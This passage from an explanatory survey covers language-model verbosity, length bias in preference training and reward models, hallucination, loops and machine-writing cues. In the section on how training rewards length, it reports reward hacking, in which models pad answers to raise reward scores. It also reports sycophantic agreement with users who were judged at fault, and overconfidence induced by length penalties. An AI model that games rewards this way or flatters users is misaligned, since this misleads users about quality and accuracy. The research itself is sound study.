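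Mozo Quesada and colleagues got better results by having the model write the story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names to fill them. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.8%. Adding a program that rejected names already used too often reduced it to 0.4%, and the names stayed closer to real ones, but this used about 3.3 times the original number of tokens. The method changes only the names. When the prompts had no pictograms, the stories had similar content whatever the characters were called.

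## Why do language models write more than the question needs?

To measure verbosity, researchers first have to decide how long a sufficient answer would be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues did this for YapBench, a test of 304 English prompts that need only a very short reply (*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, 2026).

### Measuring excess length

Sixty of the prompts contain little or no information, such as "42", "help" or a row of dots, and call for a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. They revised or dropped prompts if reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum. If this answer has $B$ characters and the model's reply has $L$, the excess is

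$$\max(0,\;L-B)$$

The count leaves out formatting symbols, as well as hidden reasoning if the provider reports it separately.

One prompt is a question about the largest planet in our solar system. The sufficient answer, "Jupiter", has 7 characters, and "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50, an excess of 43. An excess of 40 or 50 characters on a factual question may therefore mean only that the model answered in a full sentence. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the full sentence about Jupiter and then added the planet's mass, its diameter and the number of Earths that would fit inside.

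The table gives the median excess in characters for eight of the 76 models. The overall score is the average of the three medians.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Facts | One-line code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
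| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 76 models, had the lowest score, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but release dates explain only about 4% of the variation. The same model can also be brief in one category and wordy in another. Grok 4 gives a bare line of code but writes at length about a simple fact, while GPT-4o does the reverse. These patterns look more like habits from post-training than a result of ability.

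Switching on reasoning had no consistent effect on the excess length of the visible answer. It made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5, halved the excess for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tripled it for Qwen-Plus.

YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, so a short wrong answer gets a perfect score. It also counts some useful text as excess. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation. Many people expect the Sahara and might think "Antarctica" alone was a mistake.

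But extra text gives a model more chances to be wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. It would not have contradicted itself if it had stopped after its first sentence.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Figures for later models often count all the tokens a model uses on a task, not just those in its answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its Coding Agent Index. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, it also used fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance on the Intelligence Index. However, a model can save tokens in its working and still pad the answer the user reads. Newer models are also not always more concise. Claude Opus 5, for example, gives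 longer answers by default.

### How training rewards length

The best-supported explanation is post-training on preferences. Judges choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Training then makes long answers more probable, even when the extra text doesn't help the reader. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. *ODIN*, a 2024 paper on reward models, calls verbosity the most common form in practice.

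Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured each step with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote good and bad replies as instructed.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
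| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Average length before → after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the untrained version, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the untrained version, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the third row by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the rewards within each band before and after training. If training had improved answers without lengthening them, rewards would have risen within the bands. On WebGPT they hardly rose, and nearly all the gain came from answers getting longer. The figure for Stack may be higher partly because answers there were already close to a length limit before training.

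For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. This worked about as well as the real reward model. The judges in these comparisons were simulated with OpenAI models, which may favour length themselves, but their choices didn't depend on length alone. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained for length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that it did better because training also penalised the model for straying too far from its original behaviour. The penalty would discourage empty repetition, so the model would have to reach the target length by adding description.

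Training can amplify a weak preference for longer answers, so a preference of 56% could more than double their length. Suppose judges choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, and the model initially writes each with the same probability. As with favoured words, training raises the odds of the judges' preference to the power $1/\beta$, so the model's odds of writing the longer answer become $(56/44)^{1/\beta}$.

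| $\beta$ | Probability of the longer answer after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) tested these three values of $\beta$ in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in a set of dialogues, and 8% longer in a set of summaries. But the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer ones, as the theory predicts.

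Reward models may also exaggerate the judges' preference for longer answers because length is easy to learn. Those that Singhal and colleagues trained had low confidence on most pairs of answers. When their confidence was high, they usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of their high-confidence mistakes also came from scoring the longer answer higher. On WebGPT, the reward model matched the human choice 61.5% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have matched it 55.7% of the time.

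### AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges because they cost much less than people. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared two such judges with human choices between pairs of conversations. People tended to prefer the longer reply, but the models did so even more. The measure of bias was

$$P(\text{disagrees}\mid\text{people chose the shorter})-P(\text{disagrees}\mid\text{people chose the longer})$$

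where "disagrees" means that the AI judge made the opposite choice to the person. The result was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 disagreed with people on, say, 20% of the pairs in which they chose the longer reply, it would disagree on 53% of those in which they chose the shorter one.

Some early language-model judges even rewarded obvious padding. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers lengthened lists by repeating their items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 rated the padded list higher more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. GPT-4 could therefore detect crude repetition and still be biased towards length in ordinary conversations.

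These judge models are now old, and the human choices don't prove which reply was better. Saito and colleagues argue that a judge should consider length, since a longer answer may be more helpful. Their measure shows only that the models gave length more weight than people did.

### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have since tried to train this bias out of reward models, and sometimes they overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a Llama model write a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A good reward model should score the padded and unpadded correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

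They then removed the length signal from the reward models. They took each model's average internal state for padded solutions and subtracted its average state for concise ones. The difference, scaled to a length of one, gives a direction $p$ that represents length. Before the model computed the reward for an answer with internal state $h$, they replaced $h$ with

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies in that direction. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the removal.

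| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths. Its 84% on padded solutions came almost entirely from the length signal, and it fell to about chance when that signal was removed. The four newer models could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but did worse when the correct solution was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, preferred an incorrect solution to a padded correct one 44% of the time. Removing the length signal closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but made little difference for Skywork-Llama-8B.

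A reward model may reasonably score a concise solution above a padded one, but it shouldn't score a wrong solution above either. Some of the lower scores may be due to mistakes that a model introduced into the explanation while padding the solution. However, on a broad set of prompts and answers, the newer models' rewards still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Part of that rise could be justified, because harder questions need longer answers and better answers often contain more detail.

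In practice, removing the length signal helped only a little, raising average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems.

### Length penalties

A developer can also subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token in an answer. The right amount would cancel the bias toward length while still rewarding useful text. Suppose again that judges choose an answer with 100 tokens of padding 56% of the time, and one with 100 tokens of good explanation 70% of the time. A penalty that reduces the first figure to 50% reduces the second to 65%, so training would still favor the explanation. A penalty five times as large would reduce the second figure to 41%, and training would then discourage good explanations too.

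Park and colleagues added such a penalty to direct preference optimisation. Penalised models trained at a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as short as those of unpenalised models trained at $\beta=0.5$, but their win rates were nearly 20% better on dialogues and 15% better on summaries. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers, but that bias is unlikely to explain the improvement because the answers were about the same length.

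Earlier attempts with a separate reward model were less successful. Singhal and colleagues tested remedies on three collections of preference data, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and none worked on all three. A direct penalty on length made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it shortened the answers, but the resulting model won only 44% of comparisons with the normally trained one. Balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked very well on Stack, where the trained model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the normally trained model. On RLCD, balancing left most of the reward model's length bias in place.

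Other remedies try to separate length from quality. *ODIN* does this within the reward model. Length-controlled scoring, which Borisov and colleagues describe, does it when comparing finished models, by estimating how much a difference in length affects the judge's choices and removing that effect from the win rate. The resulting rankings agree better with those from a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. This reduces what a developer can gain from a long-winded model, though it doesn't shorten answers by itself.

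### When one bias replaces another

Discouraging long answers can push a model towards a different fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and length penalties of different sizes, running the training four times for each size.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
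| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The model became less accurate but more confident, and its stated confidence also became a worse indicator of which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems.

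Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, because a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds tokens. Reward models already penalize such phrases. In the study by Fein and colleagues, adding one to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. The explanation fits the rise in confidence, but it is less clear why the model also answered fewer questions correctly. Shorter replies may have left it less room to work out or recall a fact before answering. The experiment tested only one small model and can't separate these causes.

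Agreement with the user is another fault that a length penalty might encourage. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour them. In the training experiment, however, the models gave way to users no more often than before.

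Standard tests of reward models can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that reduced the correlation between length and reward across a whole set of prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

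They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, because the outcome depends on what the language model writes after training. They advise training a model with the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to select among a model's answers, and then measuring confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. The remedies may still have worked, but most developers who use them can't yet know what else has changed.

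### When longer answers are better

Preferring a longer answer isn't always a bias. Borisov and colleagues cite an analysis that found longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. They also cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and more complex ones only when the event required them. A model usually doesn't know how much the user already understands, so any default length will be wrong for some people.

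The working a model writes before its answer is a separate case, because it can help the model even if nobody reads it, as it did in counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. *Elongation*, a short online glossary entry, notes that training on checkable tasks can encourage longer working for this reason, even when the reward depends only on the final answer.

The habit of writing out long working can spread to ordinary conversation. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes adding more examples of long working to the training of its chat models. Scores on science and mathematics improved, but the models also began to reflect too much, talk to themselves and go back over their steps, which the developers considered unnatural in a chatbot. Keeping the working separate from the answer avoids much of this conflict for the reader, though the extra tokens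 still cost money.

Long working doesn't always help, either. In a 2024 study that Borisov and colleagues cite, models received mathematics questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Many calculated anyway and sometimes got the answer wrong as a result. (Models also tend to write more when they are unsure, which is another possible source of length.)

### Separating useful length from padding

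A study can't identify padding from word counts alone, and each available method detects only part of it. Singhal and colleagues compared answers within narrow length bands, which shows whether training improved anything besides length, but not whether readers needed the extra words. Fein and colleagues padded a correct solution, which tests how the judge responds to padding, but not whether a model's own answers are padded.

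A third method shortens an answer and checks whether any information is lost. It detects repetition but can miss irrelevance. Gemini's facts about Jupiter don't repeat each other, so a shortened version would have to keep most of them even though the user asked only for a name. YapBench detects that kind of excess because it judges an answer by what the question needs, but this works only for questions with an obvious minimum answer. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail helps, such as teaching and step-by-step instructions, so that the test doesn't reward models for being too brief.

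The most direct way to test longer answers for padding would be to give some of the people who asked the full reply and others a shortened one, then measure their reading time, whether they could complete their task and whether they had to ask again. If the shorter version saved time and led to no more mistakes or follow-up questions, the text that was cut was padding for those readers. The same text might still help beginners, so the study would need to report results separately by readers' level of knowledge.

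## Do the faults have a common cause?

A model that lacks a fact still has to pick a next token. It might invent something, repeat earlier text, or add filler that makes no claim. If so, hallucinations, loops and some verbosity would share a cause, and suppressing one could produce more of another.

In this debate, "uncertainty" can mean that the model lacks a fact or that it spreads its probability over many possible answers. The two often occur together, but a model that lacks a fact can still give a high probability to a false answer.

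### Lists with too few answers

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, call these responses fallback behaviours. They tested the idea by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Each of the 95 questions had at most 15 answers, and the models completed the lists with greedy decoding. An item counted as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that.

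Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more. The same shift from repetition to invention occurred during pretraining and, in most of the models tested, after instruction tuning. In lists about people who don't exist, such as a fictitious comics artist, Pythia models with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of the items and larger ones over 30%.

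Within a list, correct answers usually came first, then invented ones, then repetitions. Part of this order follows from the scoring, because the first item can't be a repetition and no item can be correct once the real answers have run out. Even a model whose uncertainty never changed would repeat itself more as the list grew. If it drew every item at random from the same ten names, the chance of a repetition would be zero for the first item, 61% for the tenth and 92% for the 25th. The comparisons between models are better evidence because all the models completed the same lists, though a larger model may have more names to draw on.

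The pattern held when the prompt no longer asked for an impossible 25 facts. As Pythia models grew, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Asking for only the facts they were sure of made nearly all the instruction-tuned models invent more.

Ivgi and colleagues add that a model's uncertainty may not be visible in its token probabilities, because a fallback can get a high probability once the model has started on it. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because token probabilities could then support it but not count against it. A fair test needs a separate check of the model's knowledge.

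Results from newer models are mixed. Duan and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B got stuck repeating sentences on 10.4% of LoopBench tasks, compared with 1.7% for the base version. More training led to more repetition, the opposite of what Ivgi and colleagues' order predicts. However, LoopBench consists of puzzles and calculations, not factual lists. The Gemma 4 lists described earlier fit the hypothesis better, because suppressing loops in the largest model often made it correct itself endlessly over a title it apparently couldn't recall.

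### Longer answers from unsure models

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, propose that models also use extra words when they are unsure. They call this verbosity compensation and define it as a model that was told to be concise giving a reply that could be shorter without losing information. They gave 14 models questions with answers of at most three words and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. Across five sets of questions, GPT-4o's replies were verbose 15% to 50% of the time, and 29% on average. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, 14%.

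Some of these replies look like hedges. One model answered "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset, instead of 3,029. Another listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, but the answer was bunny costumes. Other replies repeated the question or added unnecessary details.

Concise replies were more accurate in about nine out of ten combinations of model and question set. On average, they contained 12 percentage points more of the correct answer's words, even though longer replies have more room for them. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with the length of the reply in each. They suggest that when no informative word stands out, the model starts with a safe one, such as a word from the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence.

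If hard questions caused both mistakes and long replies, different models should be verbose on the same questions. Another of the experiments suggests that they mostly aren't. Whenever a weaker model's reply was verbose, a stronger model answered instead, so the final reply was verbose only if both models were. Mistral 7B was verbose on 54% of the questions and GPT-4o on 29%, so the overlap would be about 15% if the two were unrelated. It was 16%. For two other pairs, the overlap was 11% and 12%, compared with about 7% expected by chance. If uncertainty causes this verbosity, it must mostly be the individual model's uncertainty rather than the general difficulty of the question.

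Longer working is similarly associated with error in reasoning models. In *U-Space* (2026), the median length of working was 1.3 to 4.8 times as great for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark, though the lengths overlapped a lot. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that length was also a useful sign of error in models without reasoning training. Long working may reflect a harder problem rather than padding. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to write more on problems that take people longer, although the correlations are weak (0.16 to 0.30). Longer working also creates more opportunities for both mistakes and corrections, according to *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026).

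### Answers that change from sample to sample

When a model invents a detail, asking again often produces a different one. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this to look for hallucinations in 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3. For each passage, they sampled 20 more versions at a temperature of 1 and checked whether these supported each sentence of the original. In their example, "footballer" is a likely continuation of "Lionel Messi is a", but after "John Smith is a" many occupations are about equally likely, so each sample may give a different one.

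Different wordings can have the same meaning, however. Farquhar and colleagues therefore put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and compute the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version of this semantic entropy, $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Suppose a model answers five times when asked what year the Forth Bridge opened (1890).

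| Sample | Answers that agree | Answers that split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1890. | 1890. |
| 2 | In 1890. | It opened in 1890. |
| 3 | It opened in 1890. | In 1882. |
| 4 | The bridge opened in 1890. | 1898. |
| 5 | The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | The bridge opened in 1901. |
| **Entropy of the wordings** | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0 | 1.33 |

All the wordings within each column differ, so their entropy is $\ln 5=1.61$ in both. By meaning, the first column has one group and an entropy of zero. The second has a group of two answers and three groups of one:

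$$-(0.4\ln 0.4+3\times 0.2\ln 0.2)=1.33$$

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time. For entropy based on token sequences, the figure was 69%. Many hallucinations therefore come with uncertainty. Some self-contradictions may too, since Li and colleagues found higher entropy where stories contradicted themselves.

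### Wrong answers that stay the same

A model that answered "1898" five times would also have a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for consistent errors, which they attribute to other mechanisms, such as misconceptions in the training data.

Models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question again. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) put each question three times to four models with seven or eight billion parameters. One model answered all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the same wrong answer appeared at least twice in 16% to 77% of hallucinations. Some of these matches may be chance, since only two of the three answers had to agree.

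Consistent errors may also make up a growing share of the total as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors that varied between samples were much less common in larger models, while consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning made wrong answers less frequent, but it raised the match rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems.

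A consistent wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has the right one stored. Baseball is popular in Japan, so it may be the most likely guess for a Japanese athlete the model has no information about. *HACK* (2025) avoids this problem by looking at hallucinations on questions the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models repeat some of these high-certainty hallucinations across different settings, so they aren't just due to chance in sampling, and neither meaning of uncertainty explains them.

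### Faults with no missing fact

Uncertainty may start some loops but doesn't keep them going. Duan and colleagues found that before reasoning models begin to repeat sentences, they often reach an impasse, with many points where the text could go in several directions. Once the loop begins, entropy drops to nearly zero. Other loops, such as those Mahaut and Franzon produced with human-written openings, start without such an impasse.

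In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) show that training can strongly affect which fault appears. They gave copies of a Mistral model different kinds of extra training and had each summarise 240 financial texts with greedy decoding. They then used a program to check the summaries for sums of money that weren't in the source.

| Extra training | Summaries with an invented sum |
|---|---|
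| None | 5% (nearly all false alarms) |
| 1,000 examples of financial writing | 83% |
| 3,500 examples of financial writing | 65% |
| 3,500 mixed examples, including calculations | 91% |

The invented figures were often the same whatever the source text. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries by the model with mixed training. A figure repeated like this is both a hallucination and an overused phrase. Given a text that reported 142% growth and no sums of money, the same model wrote that revenue was USD 1.3 billion and had grown by 11%. The original model summarised that text correctly, so the extra training caused the error.

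The model trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing, by contrast, looped even though its input contained the facts. On all 27 synthetic inputs in Li and Liu's check, it repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, mostly with correct figures from the source. Li and Liu suggest that it had learned the format too rigidly and hadn't learned when to stop.

However, the two faults are harder to separate than this check suggests. The 65% in the table is 155 summaries, and only 80 of the sources were real company filings. So at least 75 of the 160 summaries of synthetic texts must also have contained a sum that the program classed as invented.

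Overused phrases and ordinary verbosity fit the hypothesis worst. A story's hero has no correct name, so a missing fact doesn't explain why a model keeps picking Elias. Post-training appears to have narrowed the model's choices, which reduces its uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro surely had little uncertainty about which planet is largest when it added Jupiter's mass and diameter to its answer. Length bias in preference training explains the added details better than uncertainty does.

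### The trade-off in decoding

Decoding settings can turn one fault into another. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for Pythia-12B, the model repeated itself less but invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Suppose a model has listed every correct name it knows, and now gives one of those names a probability of 40% and each of six wrong names 10%. If it always chooses the most likely name, it will repeat itself, but if it samples from these probabilities, it will give a wrong name 60% of the time.

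| Temperature | Repeats a name | Invents an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |

Changing the temperature can't supply a correct answer that the model doesn't have. When the model does have one, random sampling can still pick a wrong answer, as in the earlier example about Australia's capital. In longer texts, unlikely tokens can also cause drift away from the subject. Less randomness keeps the text on its subject but makes loops more likely. In Duan and colleagues' tests, loops of digits still occurred even at a temperature of 1.

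This trade-off is weak evidence for a common cause. Probabilities always add up to 1, so making repetition less likely must make something else more likely. But the trade-off means that a developer who reports fewer loops after raising the temperature should also report how many false statements the model makes.

### Causes of each fault

Uncertainty contributes to several of the faults but doesn't determine which one appears. An unsure model can also abstain. In Ivgi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B often did this by ending its list early or changing the subject. Whether a model abstains depends largely on its training, including whether its developers' tests reward guessing.

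| Fault | Main cause | Does uncertainty play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Facts that the model lacks or fails to retrieve, and training that favours guessing | Often, but some false answers are confident and consistent |
| Self-contradiction | Details that nothing has settled, or earlier text that the model fails to use | Probably, for invented details |
| Loop | Learned copying that reinforces itself | Sometimes at the start, but not once the loop is established |
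| Overused phrase | Post-training that narrows the model's choices | Little sign of it |
| Verbosity | Preference training that rewards length | Sometimes, as a form of hedging |

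## Why do readers take these faults as signs of machine writing?

A fault is evidence that a machine wrote a text only if it is more common in machine writing than in human writing. People who use chatbots have often seen them invent references or pad answers, but rarely know how often human writers do the same. They can therefore take these faults as stronger evidence than they are.

### How much a cue is worth

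A cue is a feature of a text from which a reader infers that a machine wrote it. Bayes' rule gives its effect, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{machine})}{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{human})}$$

The prior odds are the odds that a machine wrote the text, estimated before anyone reads it from things like its date and where it appeared. The posterior odds are the same odds after a reader notices the fault. The fraction is how often machines commit the fault divided by how often people do. If it equals 1, the fault is no evidence either way.

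In the earlier example, a phrase occurs in one of every twenty essays by a model and one of every thousand by people, so the fraction is 50. If a model wrote 1,000 of a set of 10,000 essays, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the phrase will occur in about 50 of the model's essays and 9 of the people's. An essay with the phrase therefore has an 85% chance (50 in 59) of being the model's.

The cue gets weaker if developers train the habit out of the model, or if people pick it up.

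| Situation | Model's essays with the phrase | People's essays with the phrase | Fraction | Chance that a model wrote an essay with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 85% |
| The model improves | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | 36% |
| People copy the phrase | 5% | 1% | 5 | 36% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 | 5% |

In the last row, the phrase becomes evidence of a human author, because the chance that a model wrote the essay was 10% before anyone read it.

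People may also start to avoid a phrase once it is notorious, as some scientific authors apparently did with "delve". The phrase becomes a stronger sign of machine writing if they avoid it in their own prose, but a weaker one if they delete it from text that a model wrote for them.

Not finding a cue can be almost useless as evidence of a human author, even when finding it would strongly suggest a machine. In the first row of the table, 95% of the model's essays don't contain the phrase, so not finding it only lowers the chance of a machine author from 10% to 9.6%. Loops are an extreme case, because hardly any person would repeat a sentence forty times by accident, yet few chatbot replies contain a loop.

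Readers usually combine several cues. If two cues are each five times as common in machine texts as in human ones, together they multiply the odds that a text is machine-written by 25, but only if they occur independently within each group. Gushing adjectives and a promotional tone don't, because an advertising copywriter who uses one will probably use the other. Treating them as independent would greatly overstate the odds that the copywriter's text came from a machine.

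### Readers who didn't know the author

To compare how often these faults appear in human and machine text, researchers need people to mark them without knowing which text is which. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) made the fullest early measurement in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* They gave models the first sentence of a news article from January 2020 and had them write the next paragraph. Ten trained annotators then marked the problems in these paragraphs and in some written by the journalists themselves, using Scarecrow, a scheme with ten categories. They made about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs.

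The models were two sizes of GPT-2, a similar model trained on news, and GPT-3. All are long out of date, so the error rates no longer apply, but they show that different cues can change in different ways as models improve. Factual errors, lapses of common sense and incoherent passages became rarer in larger models and were rarest in the journalists' text. Arithmetic mistakes no longer distinguished GPT-3's text from the journalists'.

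Repetition and self-contradiction were both more common in some of the larger models than in the smallest, but less common in human text than in those larger models. Text from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, contradicted itself less than text from most or all of the other models. Dou and colleagues suggest that this text was so incoherent and off-topic that it rarely made a clear point it could later contradict. A low rate of contradiction could therefore be a sign of either very good or very bad text.

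The type of repetition changed too. The smallest model repeated single words, as in dogs that are "starting to start". GPT-3 repeated itself about as often, but in longer blocks that rephrased one idea. In one paragraph, it told readers to focus on the task and not on their productivity, then not to think about becoming more productive, and then to think about being productive now. Such repetition is harder to mark as an error because each new wording changes the meaning slightly.

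Some faults are also much easier to notice than others. On average, one annotator marked 35% of the text that at least one of the other nine had marked as repetitive, but only 9% of the text that at least one of them had marked as self-contradictory. The annotators wrote longer explanations for contradictions. For example, one asked how "they" could end up with a title after losing the finale.

### The settings behind a fault

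The decoding rule had a large effect on how many errors people saw. With greedy decoding and no frequency penalty for repeated words, annotators marked more errors in GPT-3's text than in that of the larger GPT-2 model, which is less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. With greedy decoding and the full penalty, they marked fewer errors than with any other setting they saw, and about as few as in the journalists' text. Sampling more randomly made GPT-3 repeat itself less but go off topic more.

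A reader who takes repetition as a sign of machine writing is therefore partly detecting how the model was set up. The same model's writing could seem machine-made in one product and not in another, and the reader usually can't tell which settings the company chose.

The tie between GPT-3's best setting and the journalists was misleading, however. One of the researchers re-read 160 of the marked errors, half from each source, and judged whether they were real. After allowing for how common each type was, Dou and colleagues estimated that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were real, compared with 9% in the human text. (They left out stray links and advertisements that had ended up in the articles when a program copied them from the web.)

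If annotators mark 100 errors in each kind of text, about 48 of those in GPT-3's text and 9 of those in the journalists' are real. Real errors were about five times as common in the machine text, so they are a useful cue to machine writing, but the number of errors readers marked is not. These estimates rest on one person's judgement of a small sample, though the gap is wide. The results also suggest that most of the faults people find when they look for them in good prose are not real.

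### Why invention is hard to see

Dou and colleagues told the annotators not to look anything up. The annotators marked claims they knew to be false as factual errors, and claims they would have had to search for as "Needs Google". The journalists' paragraphs had the most text in the "Needs Google" category. News reports are full of names, dates and figures that an ordinary reader can't confirm from memory.

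Annotators also marked far more claims they couldn't judge without a search than claims they knew to be false. Samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs received an average of about 483 marks of the first kind and 14 of the second. An unfamiliar name with an impressive job title was, if anything, slight evidence of a human author.

This explains why a fault that people strongly associate with chatbots has so little effect on how they judge actual texts. For example, a reader can take the invented memoir attributed to the Forth Bridge's designer as a sign of machine writing only after searching for the book.

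### Opposite signs

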